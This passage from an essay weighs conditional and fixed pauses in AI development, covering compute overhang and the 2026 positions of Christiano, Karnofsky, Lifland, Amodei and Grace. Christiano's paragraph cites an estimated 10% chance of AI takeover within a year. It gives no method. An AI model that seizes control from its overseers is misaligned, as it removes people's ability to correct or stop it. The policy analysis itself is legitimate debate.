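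Much of the worry about a rush after a pause comes from imagining a fixed end date. Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would instead be a global pause that ended once developers clearly knew how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and started again before they went beyond that point. It would cover general improvements to AI capabilities, algorithmic innovations that contribute to them, and building the most useful hardware. He thought it plausible that AI should spend decades either paused or advancing in small steps between pauses.

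A conditional pause would be much less likely to end in a jump, because fewer chips would accumulate and developers could use only part of the surplus at each step. But it would require people to recognise danger early. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to track its risks, and a conditional pause needs both. If nobody can measure the risk well, officials will have to guess whether developers have met the conditions, and companies will press them to decide that they have.

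Karnofsky was much less sure about partial pauses. He warned that a temporary ban on only large training runs could lead to extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. The ban could end because someone found a method it didn't cover, because governments accepted inadequate protections, or because people decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm.

Even so, he thought a ban on larger training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support and meant it to last until there was a convincing way to limit the risks, even if it did nothing to slow hardware or algorithms. But he would have opposed a pause by executive order that was poorly enforced and likely to end when the other party took power. Chips would accumulate in both cases, but only the ban passed by Congress would give other countries a strong signal and have a good chance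 of lasting until people were ready. He stressed that these were guesses. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

The conditions can also concern what other developers do, as in Irving's plan. If a company resumed training because its rivals hadn't paused, the jump would be mostly limited to that company, since its rivals would have kept advancing. Irving admits that it may be hard to get a company to promise a pause on this condition. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its rivals were responding, and companies don't usually make decisions that way.

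The main danger of a conditional pause is that it may last a long time. If chip production continues, the agreement could collapse after years of chips accumulating, as it could under Plan A. A conditional pause is safer than a fixed one if people keep to the conditions, but it could be more dangerous if they abandon it before the conditions are met.

### Positions in late 2026

Christiano's position shows how the balance can change as dangerous AI gets closer. In 2023 he warned about overhangs, but he already thought that faster progress was probably harmful on balance and had been since about GPT-3. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he called for a pause, saying he was speaking as a private citizen.

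In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

His main argument for stopping now is that if a company slowed down for safety in the middle of an intelligence explosion, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed this, which would take at least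 months, and possibly six to twelve. He acknowledged that few people share his view.

The pause he wants would therefore protect the option of slowing down later. The 2023 argument assumed that people could use the time near the end. If a company can't slow down without having its models stolen, much of that valuable time won't be available, and a year of security work beforehand may be the only way to get it.

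Christiano now sees very little chance that the transition will look smooth, even without a pause, and thinks people will probably need to slow it somehow (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This weakens the case for avoiding a pause in order to keep progress gradual.

His old arithmetic also gives a different answer with his new forecast. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the coming year already belongs to the critical period. If late time is worth twice as much as early time, a one-year pause now gains 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.33 ordinary years. Losing half a year later costs 0.5 × 2 = 1. The pause now comes out ahead, and late time would have to be worth more than four times as much to reverse this. If the chance were one half or more, no multiple would be high enough. (Christiano didn't make this calculation, and people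 who think superintelligence is still far off would put in a much lower chance.)

The size of the rush after such a pause would depend on what companies did with their chips. If algorithms did not improve for a year while chips accumulated unused, and developers then took a year to put those chips to use, progress in the second year would be a little over one and a half times as fast as normal. The speedup would be smaller if companies spent the pause using their new chips to scale up existing methods. The overhang argument has little force for a pause as short as a year, unless AI takes over most research in the meantime.

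The AI Futures Project also wants to stop early, but for different reasons. Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. He would then have America try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The group thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows.

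That plan is weakest if the talks fail, because the pause would then end just when a rival is racing and companies would have the most reason to use everything they had accumulated. They could resume slowly only if they knew how far ahead they were. The loss might be modest if the talks took only a few months.

Amodei still rejects a pause, though not because of an overhang. In the passage Lifland quotes, he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely, but he doesn't think the evidence meets that condition. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Much of the dispute between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is about how hard alignment is, which estimates of catch-up can't settle.

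Some opponents worry instead that AI development would never restart. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk to humanity's existence. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI development stopping for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. Her view is more plausible for a pause of a year or two than for one that dismantles the industry.

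Forecasts of when the critical period will begin now differ by more than the length of most proposed pauses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI Futures Project's timelines have shortened dramatically. He puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 slightly below one half. He argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later. A one-year pause with a fixed end date could easily fail this test, because it might end before the extra time was most useful. A pause that lasts until companies have secured their models is more likely to pass, because the models would still be secure when the critical period began.
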